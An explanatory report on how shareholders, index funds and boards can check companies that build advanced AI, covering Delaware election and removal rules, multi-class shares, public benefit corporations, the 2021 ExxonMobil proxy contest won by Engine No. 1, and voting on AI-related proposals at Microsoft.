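# Shareholders, index funds and boards as a check on companies developing advanced AI

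## How shareholders appoint and remove a board

A company's shares entitle their owners to part of its profits and usually to a vote. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the directors, who form the board that controls the company. The companies that build the most advanced AI include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. All of them have shareholders and boards of some kind. In principle, the owners of an AI developer that took reckless risks could replace the people running it. Whether they could in practice depends on who holds the votes and how quickly the rules let them act, which differ a good deal between companies.

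Most people who own shares in these companies own them indirectly. A worker pays into a retirement plan, the plan buys into a fund, and the fund buys the shares. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives the right to vote stock to whoever holds it in a fiduciary capacity (on behalf of others, with a legal duty to them). The ballot therefore goes to the fund or its manager rather than to the saver. Pension funds, fund managers and sovereign wealth funds, known together as institutional investors, cast a large part of the votes at big American companies. Many of those votes come from index funds, which hold every company in a published list in proportion to its size, so their managers cannot sell a company they dislike.

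Shareholders elect directors, who appoint a chief executive. The company under that chief executive decides how to train a model, which tests it must pass and when to release it. At each link, people choose who will decide next and then have to accept that person's decisions. A saver who worries about a particular AI system is five links away from the decision about it.

Company law in the United States is state law, and a company chooses the state where it incorporates. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, focuses on Delaware as a leading choice, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated there. Tesla and SpaceX have moved their incorporation to Texas, which lets companies limit shareholder lawsuits more tightly. Delaware last amended its statute in August 2026, but *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), by the law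 firm Richards, Layton & Finger, lists changes to only three sections, none of which deals with electing or removing directors.

### The board manages the company

The central rule, in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, is that the business and affairs of every corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter is the company's founding document, and the bylaws are a more detailed set of rules beneath it. Every American state has an equivalent rule. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, remarks that shareholders do not run the business, although people like to think they own and run it.

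Boards rarely manage a company day to day, but they appoint its officers, including the chief executive, and can dismiss them. A majority shareholder does not have this power. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2015) describes a case in which a majority shareholder tried to appoint officers directly and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, invalidated the attempt. Shareholders can amend bylaws, but their power to do so is narrower than the board's and does not extend to managing the business. A majority owner who wants a different chief executive has to persuade the board or change its membership first.

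Directors can act faster than shareholders, unless one shareholder holds most of the votes. Unless the company's documents require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can make a decision. On a board of nine, five directors can meet by video call and three of them can dismiss the chief executive. Directors can also act in writing without a meeting, but only if all of them consent.

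### Electing directors

Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. If a company goes 13 months without one, any shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order it. The board normally sets a record date between 10 and 60 days before the meeting, and whoever holds shares on that date can vote. Few shareholders attend, and most vote by proxy, using a form called a proxy card to authorise someone else to cast their votes as they instruct. Institutional investors often take recommendations from proxy advisers, firms that study the ballot for them. The ballot usually needs little study because the board has nominated exactly as many people as there are seats.

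The default standard is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes fill the seats. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* likens it to "first past the post". In an election without rivals, a single vote is enough to win. If ten people stand for ten seats and the holders of 95% of the shares withhold their votes from one of them, that candidate still wins with the other 5%. Because a vote against a candidate would have no legal effect, the card in such an election offers the choice to "withhold" a vote instead. *Universal Proxy Rules*, a fact sheet from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that a card must offer "against" only where a vote against has legal effect under state law.

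Many large companies have moved to majority voting, under which a director needs more votes for than against. If the shareholders themselves adopt such a bylaw, the board cannot repeal it. But a Delaware director stays in office until a successor is elected, the director resigns, or shareholders remove the director, so an unopposed director who loses the vote can stay on the board. Companies try to prevent this by having directors sign resignations in advance that take effect if they fail to win a stated vote. Delaware lets a company make these resignations irrevocable, but many policies let the board decide whether to accept them. A vote against an unopposed director is a public rebuke, and boards often respond to it, but it does not elect a replacement.

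To elect someone other than the board's nominee, a shareholder has to nominate a rival candidate and campaign for votes. The board campaigns with the company's money, while the challenger pays its own costs and has no automatic right to repayment. Until 2022, each side also sent out its own proxy card listing its own candidates. A shareholder who attended the meeting could choose candidates from both sides, but one who voted by proxy had to use one side's card.

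The SEC (2021) ended this by requiring a universal proxy card, which lists every nominee from both sides, in contested elections at meetings after 31 August 2022. Challengers must name their candidates by a deadline and solicit a minimum share of the voters. The change helps most where investors doubt one or two directors but don't want to elect a challenger's whole slate. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Universal Proxy in Contested Elections* (2021) suggests that the new card would probably have changed the course of an earlier contest at the chemical company DuPont, and perhaps the result. The card makes no difference at companies where one person already holds most of the votes.

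### Removing directors between elections

In principle, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the entire board, without waiting for the annual meeting. The majority is of all the votes that exist, not just those cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the director. Shareholders can remove a director for cause, which requires serious wrongdoing, or without cause, which means nobody has to give a reason. A disagreement over strategy, such as how fast to release new AI models, would not normally count as cause.

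A company may stagger its board by dividing the directors into as many as three classes, with one class standing for election each year. Shareholders can then remove directors only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If a board has nine directors in three equal classes, a challenger who wins every available seat at the 2027 meeting, however large the margin, has three of the nine and must win again in 2028 to get a majority.

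Under the Delaware Code, the board or anyone authorised by the charter or bylaws may call a special meeting for a vote between annual meetings. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211* gives the chair and large shareholders as typical examples of those authorised. If the charter and bylaws authorise no shareholders to do so, shareholders have to wait for the annual meeting.

Shareholders can also act by written consent, without holding a meeting or giving advance notice. They sign consents and deliver them to the company. The consents have the force of a vote if holders of enough votes deliver them within 60 days of the first delivery. Delaware law allows this unless the company's charter forbids it, and the charters of listed companies often do. Where the right exists, it is mainly useful to a dominant shareholder. Someone with a majority of the votes could remove a board whose directors don't serve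 staggered terms and name a new one in an afternoon, before the other shareholders knew about it.

Boards also change without a shareholder vote. Unless the company's documents provide otherwise, the remaining directors fill vacancies and any new seats. If half the board resigns under pressure, for example, the other half picks the replacements. The Court of Chancery can order an election when the sitting directors make up less than a majority of the whole board, but only if holders of at least 10% of the voting stock ask for one.

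A charter may give the holders of a particular class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. This provision matters a great deal at AI companies, where the class can belong to a founder or to a mission guardian, a body that has no ordinary investor's stake and appoints directors to protect the company's stated purpose.

### Shares with unequal votes

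Each share carries one vote by default, but a company's charter can give some shares more votes than others, or no votes at all. A company that does this has multi-class shares. This structure appeals to founders because they can sell most of the company and keep control of it.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each, and outside shareholders own the other 90 with one vote each. "Outside shareholders" here means holders who are not founders, managers or bodies with special voting shares.

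- Founder: 10 × 10 = 100 votes
- Outside shareholders: 90 × 1 = 90 votes
- Founder's part of the total: 100 ÷ 190 = 52.6%

The founder can elect every director with a tenth of the shares, even if every other shareholder objects. The founder can also block any attempt to remove a director, because where the Delaware statute refers to a majority of such a company's stock, it means a majority of the votes rather than of the shares.

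If a founder owns a fraction *f* of the shares, and each of those shares carries *k* votes while every other share carries one, the founder's part of the vote is *kf* ÷ (*kf* + 1 − *f*). This is more than half when *f* is greater than 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). At ten votes a share, the threshold is one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. At twenty votes, it is below 5%. A founder can sell shares almost down to that threshold and still keep a majority of the votes.

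By the same arithmetic, a resolution can fail even when outside shareholders strongly support it. Suppose a resolution at the company above fails with 40% of the 190 votes, or 76 votes. If the founder cast all 100 founder votes against it, those 76 came from the 90 that outside shareholders hold, so about 84% of the outside vote was in favour.

Stock exchanges call a listed company a "controlled company" if one person or group elects most of its directors, and they exempt it from some of their rules on board independence.

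### Proposals and lawsuits

Shareholders who cannot win a board election have weaker tools, such as the shareholder proposal, a resolution that a shareholder puts to a vote at the company's meeting. Under the federal Rule 14a-8, which the SEC (2026) has proposed to abolish, a shareholder who meets certain conditions can require the company to include the proposal in its own voting materials. Without that right, the shareholder would generally have to prepare separate materials and send them to every voter, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*.

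Most shareholder proposals are advisory, or "precatory" in legal terms. A draft Delaware definition covers any request for action by the company or its board, including a request for a report (National Law Review, *Delaware Considers a Path for Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). The board may decline a request even if it wins 90% of the vote. Doing so would be unwise if the same investors could vote the directors out the next year, but if they can't, there is little besides publicity to press the board to comply.

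Shareholders' other instrument is the lawsuit. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. A breach injures the company, but the board decides whether the company sues, and boards seldom sue their own members. A derivative suit lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XIII. Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders*, the plaintiff must have owned shares at the time of the conduct in question or have received them since by operation of law, such as by inheritance. This prevents people from buying shares after a scandal in order to sue over it. Ordinarily the plaintiff must also ask the board to sue first, or show why asking would be pointless.

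Suits over bad decisions mostly fail because, under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that read the safety reports on a new model, discussed them and approved the release would be very hard to hold liable, even if the release went badly.

A different standard, from the Caremark line of cases, applies when directors fail to look for problems. The name comes from a 1996 decision about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly made illegal payments for patient referrals. The Court of Chancery reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then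 consciously ignore its reports. Both are breaches of loyalty, which matters because a charter can shield directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

Plaintiffs rarely win on this theory, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened it somewhat. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for receiving reports on it, although food safety was an ice cream company's most important legal risk. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. By analogy, an AI developer's board would be exposed to a similar suit if it never asked about the dangers of the company's models. A board that received regular briefings on those dangers and went ahead anyway would face much less legal risk.

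Courts also tie the duty closely to breaches of law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a Caremark claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. It did so in part because the shareholders could not point to a law the company had broken. Where few laws govern how a company trains and tests its models, shareholders have little basis for such a claim.

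Getting evidence is another difficulty. A shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect the minutes of board meetings and the papers that directors received. Mondaq's *Drafting of Corporate and M&A Documents for 2025 Delaware General Corporation Law* summarises the March 2025 amendments that narrowed this right. To get other specific records, a shareholder must now generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. Internal messages in which engineers warned their managers about a model would usually be subject to this stricter test. Another limit of a Caremark suit is that shareholders bring it after the harm, to recover money.

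### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted that benefit. The statement must include the objectives and standards the board chose and an assessment of the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its governing documents require it.

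The form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does much less to make them do so. People affected by the company have no claim under the balancing rule, because the statute provides that the rule creates no duty to them. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need a stake of $2 billion. If the same company were listed, they would need only $2 million, or 0.002%.

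Winning such a suit is harder than bringing it. A director's decision satisfies the duty if it is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Hardly any decision with a respectable business reason would fail that test. If the director has no conflict of interest, failing to strike the balance does not count as disloyalty unless the charter says it does, so directors keep their usual protection against damages.

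*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that there has been very little public litigation over company purpose and that many scholars doubt the statute can hold directors to account if they sacrifice the public's interests. It adds that the form may be nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who consider other people's interests. It is also odd to leave enforcement to shareholders, since they have the least reason to complain when a company puts profit ahead of its mission.

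### What shareholders may not do

None of these powers lets shareholders order a particular decision. If holders of 80% of the votes at an AI company wanted it to delay a new model by six months for further testing, they could pass a resolution asking for the delay, but the board could refuse. They could not impose the delay through a bylaw, because a bylaw may not take management of the business away from the board. The charter could in theory reserve such a decision to the shareholders, but amending it requires the board's agreement as well as a shareholder vote.

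Shareholders who want a company to delay releasing a model can replace the directors with people who seem likely to favour waiting. The new directors would then owe the company their own judgment, even if it differed from what the shareholders had hoped for. They might read the test results, which the shareholders had never seen, and release the model on schedule.

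## ExxonMobil, 2021: a board election that index funds decided

In May 2021, shareholders of ExxonMobil, the largest American oil and gas company, elected three directors whom its management opposed. Engine No. 1, a hedge fund less than six months old with about 0.02% of the shares, had nominated them. The contest is the best-known case in which index funds, voting shares bought with savers' money, overruled the management of a very large company.

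### A weak company and a small challenger

Exxon's investors had good reason to be dissatisfied. In the decade to February 2020, just before the pandemic, its shares returned 28%, against 85% for its average peer and 275% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to *Engine No. 1*, a business school case study (Henisz, 2023). Between 2010 and late 2020, its market value halved and its net debt rose from $8 billion to $63 billion, according to *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021). In November 2020 it announced $20 billion of write-offs and 14,000 layoffs, but management planned to stay on the same course.

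Big shareholders had already tried milder measures. Reuters' *BlackRock Investors Refused to Back Two Key Directors at Exxon Mobil* (2016) reported an early protest by BlackRock, one of the three largest index fund managers along with Vanguard and State Street. In 2017 BlackRock and Vanguard supported a resolution asking Exxon to assess and disclose its climate risks, and in 2020 BlackRock again voted against some of the board's nominees. None of these votes put a new person on the board.

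Chris James, who had made a fortune investing in technology, founded Engine No. 1. Charlie Penner, a lawyer who had run shareholder campaigns at another fund, led its campaign at Exxon. Penner told Henisz that shareholders who run such campaigns usually want a transaction or a particular change, but that nothing would happen at Exxon without new directors, because the existing ones had gone along with a failing strategy.

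### The campaign

Engine No. 1 wrote to the board on 7 December 2020. It asked for new directors with experience in energy, a stricter test for spending on oil and gas projects, more investment in clean energy, and executive pay tied more closely to shareholders' returns. CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, endorsed the campaign at once. It owned more than $300 million of Exxon stock, compared with Engine No. 1's holding of about $40 million.

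Sharfman (2021), in *The Illusion of Success*, a critique of the campaign, reproduces Engine No. 1's account of the talks that followed. On 22 January the fund met Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, and its lead independent director by video. The lead director said that the fund's candidates did not meet the board's criteria, which favoured people who had run very large companies. Five days later Engine No. 1 gave formal notice that it would nominate four people:

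- Gregory Goff, who had worked in the energy industry for more than 40 years
- Kaisa Hietala, who had run the renewable products business of the Finnish refiner Neste
- Alexander Karsner, a former US assistant secretary of energy
- Anders Runevad, a former chief executive of the wind turbine maker Vestas

The choice of candidates reflected Penner's criticism of the existing board. In December 2020 none of Exxon's independent directors had worked in the oil and gas industry, and he thought this left them unable to challenge management.

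The financial case, according to Van Wert, was that Exxon was spending heavily on reserves that would make money only if oil sold for more than $87 a barrel, while its competitors could break even at $47 to $60. The climate case used the same figures. If governments kept their promises to cut emissions, demand for oil would fall and the most expensive reserves would become worthless first. Yet Exxon planned to put only $3 billion over five years into hydrogen and carbon capture, 2.4% of its capital spending. Penner pointed out that two-thirds of the world's emissions came from countries trying to reach net zero, so Exxon's main customers had committed to buying much less of its product. An investor could see this as a business risk without caring about the climate.

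Exxon replied that it, unlike Engine No. 1, had a workable plan for a lower-carbon future. It also accused the fund of wanting to cut investment so far that it would put the dividend at risk. Engine No. 1's *Schedule 14A*, a letter to shareholders filed the week before the vote, called this a "fictitious quote". In February and March, Exxon appointed three new directors of its own choosing, which won over D.E. Shaw, a much larger hedge fund that had also been pressing for changes. Engine No. 1 briefly feared that Exxon's settlement with D.E. Shaw would cost it support, according to The New York Times' *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge Fund* (2021). But by April, the big public pension funds of California and New York State backed it.

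The fund had budgeted $30 million for the contest. It spent about $12.5 million, according to people who spoke to Herbst-Bayliss (2021) for *Little Engine No. 1 beat Exxon with just $12.5 million*. The New York Times put the figure above $15 million. Exxon expected to spend $35 million more than it normally would on an annual meeting. Engine No. 1 kept its costs down by concentrating on institutional investors and sending little mail. The pandemic also helped because its candidates could talk for hours by video with large shareholders instead of flying around the world to meet them. Penner held more than a hundred meetings with institutions.

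### How the votes fell

The two leading proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, both recommended some of Engine No. 1's four candidates. A smaller firm, Pensions & Investment Research Consultants, recommended all four, according to Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021). The recommendations and the fund managers' choices below come from *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and colleagues, 2021), and the vote counts come from Van Wert.

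| Candidate | ISS | Glass Lewis | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street | Votes (millions) | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hietala | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,511 | Yes |
| Goff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1,426 | Yes |
| Karsner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1,218 | Yes |
| Runevad | No | No | No | No | No | 295 | No |

The contest predated the universal proxy card, so each side sent out its own card. Oil & Gas 360 reported that State Street used Engine No. 1's card to vote for Hietala, Karsner and eight of Exxon's nominees. Those eight had support from both camps and received about 2.7 billion votes or more each. In effect, the other eight candidates were competing for four seats. Steven Kandarian, one of Exxon's remaining nominees, won a seat with 1.173 billion votes. Douglas Oberhelman lost with 1.145 billion, and two others received about 1.1 billion each.

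For each of Engine No. 1's candidates, the votes for and withheld add up to 1,665 million shares, about 59% of those voted in the election. The holders of these shares had evidently decided that the board needed some change, but they withheld most of their votes from Runevad, so they didn't simply support everything Engine No. 1 proposed.

The index fund managers were decisive because of their size. BlackRock held 283 million shares and Vanguard 349 million, according to Ball and colleagues, while State Street's 5.7% stake, which Business Recorder's *BlackRock backs dissident's nominees in rebuke to Exxon* gives, came to about 241 million. If they voted all these shares, they supplied:

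- Hietala: 283 + 349 + 241 = 873 million votes out of 1,511 million
- Goff: 283 + 349 = 632 million out of 1,426 million
- Karsner: 283 + 241 = 524 million out of 1,218 million

Without those votes, all three candidates would have lost. Karsner would have lost if either BlackRock or State Street alone had voted differently. Individuals owned about 47% of Exxon's shares, an unusually high proportion for such a large company. They tended to favour the board, but individuals vote less often than institutions, so the three managers held about 21% of the shares but cast close to 30% of the votes, by Van Wert's estimate.

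The three index fund managers had not started the contest and probably never would have. Vanguard has a policy of not nominating directors, and from 2015 to 2019 Vanguard and BlackRock supported fewer than 5% of shareholder proposals on environmental, social and governance matters. Critics blame this record partly on the fund managers' business ties with the companies they hold. But by 2021 all three had promised to help bring those companies' emissions down to zero by 2050. Oxford Law Blogs' *Battle for the Board* (2021) argues that Engine No. 1 timed its campaign to test whether they would act on such promises. Once Engine No. 1 had nominated its own candidates, the fund managers had to choose publicly between them and ExxonMobil's.

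The index funds explained their votes mostly in terms of the board's quality. BlackRock wanted directors with more varied experience in energy and thought Exxon's plans for the transition away from fossil fuels were inadequate. Vanguard said that Goff and Hietala would improve the board's mix of skills. State Street's co-head of stewardship, the team that votes its shares and talks to companies, told Van Wert that it was "not prescriptive on strategy". ISS concluded that Engine No. 1's case was essentially about operating performance. So the result probably wasn't a vote to shrink Exxon's oil business, though many newspapers treated it as a victory for the climate.

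Early counts at the meeting showed Engine No. 1 winning at least two seats, and Exxon called an unexpected one-hour recess, saying it needed time to count. Both sides used the hour to telephone investors. Engine No. 1 accused Exxon of delaying the close of the polls to protect its board. It took another week to establish that Karsner had beaten Oberhelman, by a margin equal to 1.7% of Exxon's shares.

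### What made the result possible

An investor trying to repeat this at an AI company would need most of the same conditions. The most basic was that each Exxon share carried one vote and no single holder had a large block. If a founder had held a majority of the votes, the 1,665 million shares voted on Engine No. 1's card would not have elected anyone. All twelve directors also stood for election at the same meeting, so Engine No. 1 could choose which four of Exxon's nominees to leave off its card.

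Exxon's poor returns mattered nearly as much. Van Wert estimates that investors who regularly supported environmental and similar resolutions could have given Engine No. 1 at most 29% of the vote, and it needed much more than that. A decade of bad results gave other investors a reason to support it. If Exxon's shares had kept pace with the market, the campaign would have had to rely on a risk that might not materialise for 20 years. A challenger worried about an AI company's safety practices might well face this problem, because the company could be taking serious risks while its share price rose.

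The rival slate also had to be credible. Institutions could review the candidates' careers, question them on video calls and compare them with the directors they would replace. This suited fund managers with shares in thousands of companies, because they didn't need to judge Exxon's drilling plans themselves.

The campaign also took time. Penner had been considering a contest at Exxon since early 2020, the public part lasted almost six months, and Exxon's calendar set the date of the vote. Exxon's investments run for decades, so a year's delay did little harm to the fund's case.

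Finally, Engine No. 1 paid for the campaign but would receive only a small share of any gain. If the new directors had added 1% to the value of a company worth $250 billion, shareholders together would have gained $2.5 billion, but a fund with 0.02% of the shares would have received only $500,000, a small fraction of what it spent. Engine No. 1 had actually earned about 20% on its stake by the end of June 2021, or roughly $8 million, which was still less than the campaign had cost. Sharfman thinks the real benefit was publicity for the index fund it launched that month under the ticker symbol VOTE. Naef (2022), in *Shareholder engagement for climate change*, also found that the campaign worked as a marketing tool, but considers such contests potentially useful because they don't depend on governments or other companies acting too.

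### What the new directors changed

Three of twelve directors can ask questions, read the board's papers and try to persuade the other nine, but they can't outvote them. According to Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, Exxon promised after the election to reach net-zero emissions by 2030 from its own operations in the Permian Basin, its main American oil region, and announced a $15 billion plan for low-carbon investment. The company had previously planned to invest $3 billion. It is hard to say how much of the increase the new directors caused, since rising oil prices had also given Exxon more money to spend.

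Exxon's oil and gas business kept growing. In May 2024 it completed the purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, another Permian producer, for $60 billion. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) reports that Exxon's output in the region had risen from the equivalent of 500,000 barrels a day at the time of the contest to 1.3 million, and was projected to reach 2 million in 2027. The three directors went along with the purchase, and a spokesman for Engine No. 1 said that the world needed oil and gas in the short term. Exxon expected the deal to reduce leaks and flaring, so that Pioneer's fields would reach net zero by 2035. That target excludes the much larger emissions from customers burning the fuel, which rise with production.

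Sharfman found no sign that the campaign had raised Exxon's share price beyond the gain that higher oil prices brought every producer, and complained that the fund behind it had never named a profitable clean energy project that Exxon was neglecting. The lack of a specific plan would be a fair criticism of a campaign to change strategy, but it has less force here because the fund managers said they were voting to change who decides on strategy. They wanted directors who understood the industry, and those directors approved more drilling when oil prices rose.

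Two years after the vote, Sharfman (2023) observed that no hedge fund had tried the same approach at another listed fossil fuel company, although Ball and colleagues had little doubt that the victory would encourage other contests over environmental and social questions. BlackRock supported almost half of environmental and social proposals in 2021, but announced in 2022 that it would probably support a smaller share, partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed the energy market (ESG Today, *BlackRock Supports Fewer Climate Resolutions at Exxon, Chevron*).

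### Exxon and its shareholders since 2024

In January 2024 Exxon sued two of its shareholders, the investment firm Arjuna Capital and the Dutch campaign group Follow This, over their proposal asking it to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The company asked a federal court in Texas to rule that it could leave the proposal off the ballot. The two shareholders withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the suit. The judge dismissed Follow This from the case and let the claim against Arjuna proceed, then dismissed that claim in June after Arjuna promised not to submit such proposals again.

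CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, opposed the whole board at the May 2024 meeting because of the suit. ESG Dive reported that Vanguard supported the directors but questioned why Exxon was still in court over a proposal that no longer existed. All the directors kept their seats. PRI's *Exxon Mobil Corporation*, a voting record kept for a network of responsible investors, shows 87.1% support for the lead independent director, Joseph Hooley, and more than 96% for Goff and Hietala, who were by then Exxon's own nominees.

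By 2026 there was little sign of a revolt. ExxonMobil's *2026 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2026) reports average support of 97.7% for its twelve directors. Shareholders also approved moving Exxon's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, with 71.3% in favour, against the advice of ISS and Glass Lewis. The advisers feared that the move would weaken shareholders' rights, because Texas lets companies require a minimum stake from anyone who wants to sue. Exxon said it had no plans to raise its threshold. Vanguard's *ExxonMobil redomiciliation* (2026) explains that its index funds voted in favour partly because Exxon had not adopted the stricter limits. By then two separate teams handled Vanguard's votes, and both reached this conclusion. *ExxonMobil shareholders approve moving company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas* (Duke, 2026) reports that the Texas attorney general sued ISS shortly after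 it published its advice, alleging that it had misled investors and citing the Exxon recommendation as one reason.

Exxon has also found a way to collect more votes from individuals. In September 2025 it obtained regulatory approval for a programme that lets small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting, but not one to vote against it. New York City's comptroller, acting for the city's police pension fund, proposed adding independent options, but this won only 23.5% of the vote in May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026) reports. If holders of another 2% of Exxon's shares had voted automatically for the board's nominees in 2021, Karsner would have lost.

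## Microsoft: index funds as the largest owners

Microsoft develops AI models, rents computing power to other developers and owns a large stake in OpenAI. In November 2023 it helped OpenAI's chief executive return to office. No founder controls Microsoft. According to its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), each share carries one vote and every director stands for election every year. Individual insiders own about 0.03% of the company, according to Simply Wall St, a share data service. Outside shareholders therefore have the legal power to replace the whole board at a single annual meeting.

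Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State (Microsoft's *Form 10-K*, 2026), so Delaware's rules do not govern its board elections. The main difference helps shareholders. A director who loses an unopposed election could stay on in Delaware, but must leave within 90 days under Washington's majority-voting rule. The remaining directors still choose the replacement.

### Who holds the votes

The three largest index fund managers are also three of Microsoft's largest shareholders. *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)*, a data page on Investing.com, lists 718 million shares for Vanguard (9.7%), 591 million for BlackRock (8.0%) and 300 million for State Street (4.0%), which together make up 21.6% of the company. The holdings have changed little since. Simply Wall St's figures for 2026 list 8.2% for BlackRock, 4.3% for State Street and 7.1% for one of the two advisory businesses that Vanguard split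 into in January.

The three managers' part of the vote is bigger than their part of the company because many other shareholders don't vote. Of Microsoft's 7.43 billion shares, 6.32 billion were represented at the December 2025 meeting (Microsoft, 2025). Of those, 1.14 billion belonged to customers who had given their brokers no instructions. Brokers may vote such shares on routine business like the choice of auditor, but not on directors or shareholder proposals. That left about 5.17 billion votes in a typical director's election. If the managers voted all their shares, they cast about 31% of those votes.

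To defeat a director, shareholders would have needed just under 2.6 billion votes against. The three managers could have supplied 62% of those, with nearly a billion more needed from other shareholders. The next largest holders, such as Capital Research and Fidelity, had between 2% and 3% each.

Nothing close to this has happened recently. In the final count from Microsoft (2025), all twelve nominees won with between 91.5% and 99.7% of the vote. Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive, received 93.5%. Hugh Johnston, the chair of the audit committee, had the lowest support, with 438 million votes against him.

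Microsoft's next annual meeting is on 8 December 2026, according to its *Annual Meeting* (2026). Johnston and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman are leaving the board then. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the board has nominated Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. In November a third director, Emma Walmsley, withdrew from the election, and Microsoft said she had no disagreement with the company. The three departing directors are a quarter of those elected in 2025. The election is uncontested, with eleven candidates for eleven seats, ten of them independent of management, according to 凤凰网's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026), a Chinese news report.

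Shareholder pressure did once win a seat on Microsoft's board. In August 2013 the company agreed, without a shareholder vote, to offer a seat to ValueAct, a hedge fund that owned less than 1% of the shares and was unhappy with the company's results. Steve Ballmer, then the chief executive, had announced his retirement a week earlier. Microsoft's share price had barely changed in a decade, and a board in that position has to assume that its large holders might support a challenger. The present board has much less reason to worry about this, because Microsoft's net profit rose 31% in the financial year to June 2026.

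### Proposals about AI

Shareholders have used proposals to question how Microsoft builds and sells AI, but no such proposal has won a majority. At the meeting on 10 December 2024, for which Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) set out the ballot, three proposals dealt with AI directly:

- The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked for a report on the risks of using other people's data improperly to train AI. It received about 36%.
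- Arjuna Capital, the investment firm that ExxonMobil had sued earlier that year, asked about the risk that Microsoft's AI would spread false information.
- As You Sow, an environmental group, asked about the risks of selling AI tools to companies that were developing new oil and gas fields.

The last two each received less than a quarter of the vote. In 2025 there were six shareholder proposals. The board opposed them all.

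| Subject of the report requested in 2025 | Votes for (millions) | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Data operations in countries with poor human rights records | 1,407 | 27.5% |
| Whether Microsoft's checks on human rights abuses by customers work | 1,337 | 26.3% |
| Oversight of the data used in AI | 684 | 13.4% |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | 448 | 8.8% |
| Censorship risks in a security programme for European governments | 40 | 0.8% |
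| Censorship in generative AI | 36 | 0.7% |

Support for a report on AI data fell by almost two-thirds in a year. The two requests were worded differently, so some of the fall may be due to the wording rather than a change in investors' views.

The human rights proposal is the most substantive test of how Microsoft controls its AI. Its lead filer, a Catholic order called the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, asks whether customers, including armed forces, are misusing Microsoft's AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the proposal, cites an Israeli military intelligence unit's use of Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Microsoft's initial review missed this, and a second review confirmed it after journalists had reported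 it. Microsoft published a summary in June 2026, which the group criticises for omitting the method and most of the findings.

The proposal is on the ballot again in December 2026. Its 56 filers own more than $300 million of shares, about 0.01% of the company, compared with $80 million the year before. *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, lists three other proposals, on climate disclosure, data operations in conflict regions, and separating the posts of chairman and chief executive. The board opposes all four. None of the proposals in 2025 or 2026 asks how Microsoft tests its most capable models or who can stop a release.

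In the published totals for 2025, the proposal on AI data received 684 million votes, fewer than Vanguard alone could have cast, so Vanguard cannot have voted all its shares for it. The two human rights proposals each received fewer votes than the three index fund managers had between them, so the three cannot all have fully supported either one.

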